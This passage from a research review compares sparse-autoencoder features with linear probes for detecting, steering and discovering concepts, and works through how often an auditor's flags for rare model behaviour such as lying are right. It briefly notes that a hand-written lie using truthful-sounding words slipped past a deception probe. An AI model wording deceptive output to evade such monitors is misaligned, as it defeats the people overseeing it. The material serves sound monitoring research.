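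Probes on raw activations have weaknesses too. In one worked example, Cundy and Gleave's probe gave a lie translated into Russian a 0.9998 probability of being deceptive, but gave only 0.07 to a lie they wrote by hand using words common in truthful answers.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

SAEs also did badly in steering at first. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) found that even simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. *Steering LLMs?* achieved its near-LoRA performance on the same benchmark, using a supervised method to choose and label features. Even on their own, the parts of the method concerned with interpretability selected features whose effects matched their labels surprisingly well.

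Testing a label therefore seems to help steering more than detection, which is limited by the information the SAE loses. But choosing SAE features with a supervised method requires examples of the concept, as do LoRA and many of the simpler alternatives, so the SAE loses the advantage of working without them.

### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Untested labels are much cheaper than tested ones, because at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported, a basic detection score costs about 30 times as much as the label itself. Labels also cover concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can only find a concept that someone chose in advance.

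Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, defend SAEs by distinguishing probing and steering, where the concept is known before the work starts, from discovery, where the concept is the output. They argue that the negative results all concern known concepts and shouldn't discourage researchers from using SAEs to find unknown ones. For example, an auditor might discover an unexpected concept that biases a model's answers, or a medical researcher might discover one that predicts patients' health.

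In an early version of Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent data, one of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The team corrected the data and doubts it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The label did not need to be tested first, because anyone could confirm the problem by counting question marks. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

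Kantamneni and colleagues dispute that such discoveries require an SAE. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, an SAE feature for full stops distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in one. The researchers then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. Another SAE feature led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong answers, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's answers. Logistic regression could also find this kind of mistake.

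These replies are convincing for checking a dataset, where the examples are already sorted into classes and a classifier can be trained immediately. They are weaker for an open-ended audit, where nobody yet knows what to sort by. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier gives a single direction, while an SAE can separate several independent patterns. Smith and colleagues caution that their SAEs had mostly revealed facts about datasets rather than models.

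Once a researcher has used an SAE to find a candidate concept, though, they can collect examples of it, test the feature and train a probe. The value of SAEs for discovery therefore depends on how many candidates pass these tests.

### Testing candidates on separate data

Particle physics is a good setting for measuring this because simulations provide the true answer for every event. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates a neutrino's direction from the light pulses it causes in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the network's final summary of each event.

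They divided a million simulated events into five sets with no overlap. They used 75% to train the SAE, 10% to choose its settings, 7% to find candidate features, 6% to confirm them and 2% for interventions. This kept the events that suggested a label separate from those that tested it. They also fixed the pass marks before each test. A candidate went through three checks:

1. **Association.** The feature must separate events with a property from events without it, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 for a primary candidate. The researchers then repeat the measurement on the confirmation set without changing anything.
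2. **Selectivity.** The feature must still separate the two groups after the researchers match them on five variables that could explain the result, such as total charge (a measure of brightness) and the number of pulses.
3. **Causal relevance.** The researchers set the feature to zero, or give it the strength it has on a contrasting event, and see how the network's output changes. The effect must exceed that of 20 control features that are active about equally often.

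The researchers ranked 13 candidates for two properties of events. "Clean" events consist almost entirely of reliable pulses, while "auxiliary-dominated" events consist mostly of pulses more likely to be noise. Only two candidates met the primary standard. A third had too weak an association but passed the matching test, so the researchers kept it as secondary. They kept a fourth without accepting it as a detector of any concept, and rejected the other nine.

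The next table compares four of the candidates. Enrichment is how many times more common the property is among the 1% of events that activate the feature most strongly than among all events.

| Feature and property | Enrichment | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640, clean | 15.4 | 0.913 | 0.818 | Primary |
| 946, clean | 15.2 | 0.601 | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 195, auxiliary-dominated | 7.1 | 0.832 | 0.827 | Primary |
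| 261, auxiliary-dominated | 19.0 | 0.661 | 0.642 | Rejected |

Someone who labelled features from their strongest activations would have thought 640 and 946 detected clean events equally well, and would have preferred 261 to 195. Testing also showed that feature 640 distinguishes bright clean events from dim ones, so the researchers changed its label from "clean" to "bright-clean".

The causal check gave different results for two outputs of the same network. Removing feature 640 changed the error in the estimated direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of that error, and removing the feature raised the prediction by more than a third. The label was accurate in both cases, but removing the feature had a large effect on only one output. An auditor who finds that a feature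 affects one output can't assume that it affects another.

The fourth candidate shows why keeping only well-labelled features is risky. Its average activity rises with brightness, but it is almost useless for telling whether a particular event is bright. Setting it to zero still increased the direction error on bright clean events by 15 degrees, far more than removing any of the accepted features did.

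Looser searches produced many more false leads. The average activity of 207 features rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, but none of them passed the matching test. Not all the accepted labels survived retraining. Feature 640 had a counterpart in all four SAEs trained from different random starts, and three of the four passed every matching test. Only the original version of feature 195 passed them all. A linear probe separated the network's largest errors from its smallest with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single feature passed the tests for this distinction.

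This routine would be harder to apply to deception. Physicists know which variables might mislead them and can measure each one. A researcher studying lies would have to work out what those variables are, such as topic, tone, length and whether the text is fiction, and could not get a model's true intentions from a simulation.

### A minimum score for labels

Another approach is to score every label and keep only the best. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for a dictionary shared by four small language models from different developers. They sampled 100 features, both common and rare, and wrote labels from one million positions in a text collection. They then scored the labels on 200,000 other positions and kept those with a clarity of at least 0.9. As *FADE* defines clarity, a score of 0.9 means that a passage written to fit the label activates the feature more strongly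 than a random passage about 95% of the time.

Most labels failed. When each feature had one label for all four models, 10.6% of label-model pairs passed. Writing a separate label for each model raised this to 21.7%. For ordinary SAEs trained on one model at a time, the pass rate was between 4.1% and 10.2%.

The labels that passed had an average clarity of 0.95 to 0.98, partly because the researchers selected them for high clarity on the same data. Their other scores are more informative. Purity averaged 0.37 to 0.46, so even these features often responded strongly to unrelated text. Output-side faithfulness averaged 0.22 to 0.41. The averages for the ordinary SAEs probably rest on only 4 to 10 labels each, so small differences between dictionaries mean little.

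A clarity rule also favours narrow labels, such as "cake recipes" in the earlier example. The rule is therefore useful for predicting whether text about a concept will activate a feature, but steering with the feature or finding out what its activity means requires other tests.

Sharing a dictionary could reduce the work of those tests, since researchers could reuse the results. Labels that passed on at least one of the four models had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. Their effects on the output transferred less reliably between models.

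The share of accurate labels in a dictionary can also differ greatly from the share that a user sees. Suppose 990 of 1,000 features have accurate labels and are each active on one token in 10,000, while the other ten have meaningless labels and are each active on half of all tokens. Then 99% of the labels are accurate, but about 98% of the labels a user sees on an average token are meaningless. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting label scores by how often each feature is active, which would expose this problem.

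### How many flags are right

When auditors use a feature to search for rare behaviour, the false-alarm rate usually matters more than anything else. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts show a behaviour. A feature with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f flags 100s of these transcripts and 99,900f of the others, so the share of flags that are right is

100s / (100s + 99,900f)

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True cases flagged | False cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
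|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 0.91 | 1% | 91 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33.4% |
| 0.68 | 0.1% | 68 | 100 | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 50 | 10 | 83.3% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten flags are wrong even if the detector catches every true case. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps far more than raising sensitivity. The rows with sensitivities of 0.91 and 0.68 use approximate rates from Cundy and Gleave's lie detector on raw activations, at two different cutoffs. Moving to the stricter cutoff would miss 23 more true cases but give an auditor about 900 fewer false alarms to read. These rates come from a dataset in which half of the answers are lies, and they might be worse on real transcripts.

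A feature whose flags are usually wrong can still be a good search tool. In the first row, an auditor who reads all 1,049 flagged transcripts finds 50 cases, compared with about one in the same number of randomly chosen transcripts. That may justify using an untested label to decide what to read, but not treating a flag as evidence of misconduct without reading the transcript.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence. Of the 98,951 transcripts that the feature in the first row doesn't flag, 50 show the behaviour, so the absence of a flag only lowers the chance of the behaviour from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

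False alarms also add up across features. If 20 features each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, the cutoff used in the Mythos Preview audit, and their false alarms were independent, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag.

Measuring these rates takes much more data than a standard label score, which often uses tens of passages. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 ordinary transcripts with no false alarms. Cundy and Gleave had about 300 validation examples and found that this was too few to set such a strict cutoff accurately. Measuring sensitivity requires real cases of the behaviour, and even 100 cases leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A researcher who has collected that much data can also train a probe on part of it and compare the probe with the feature on the rest.
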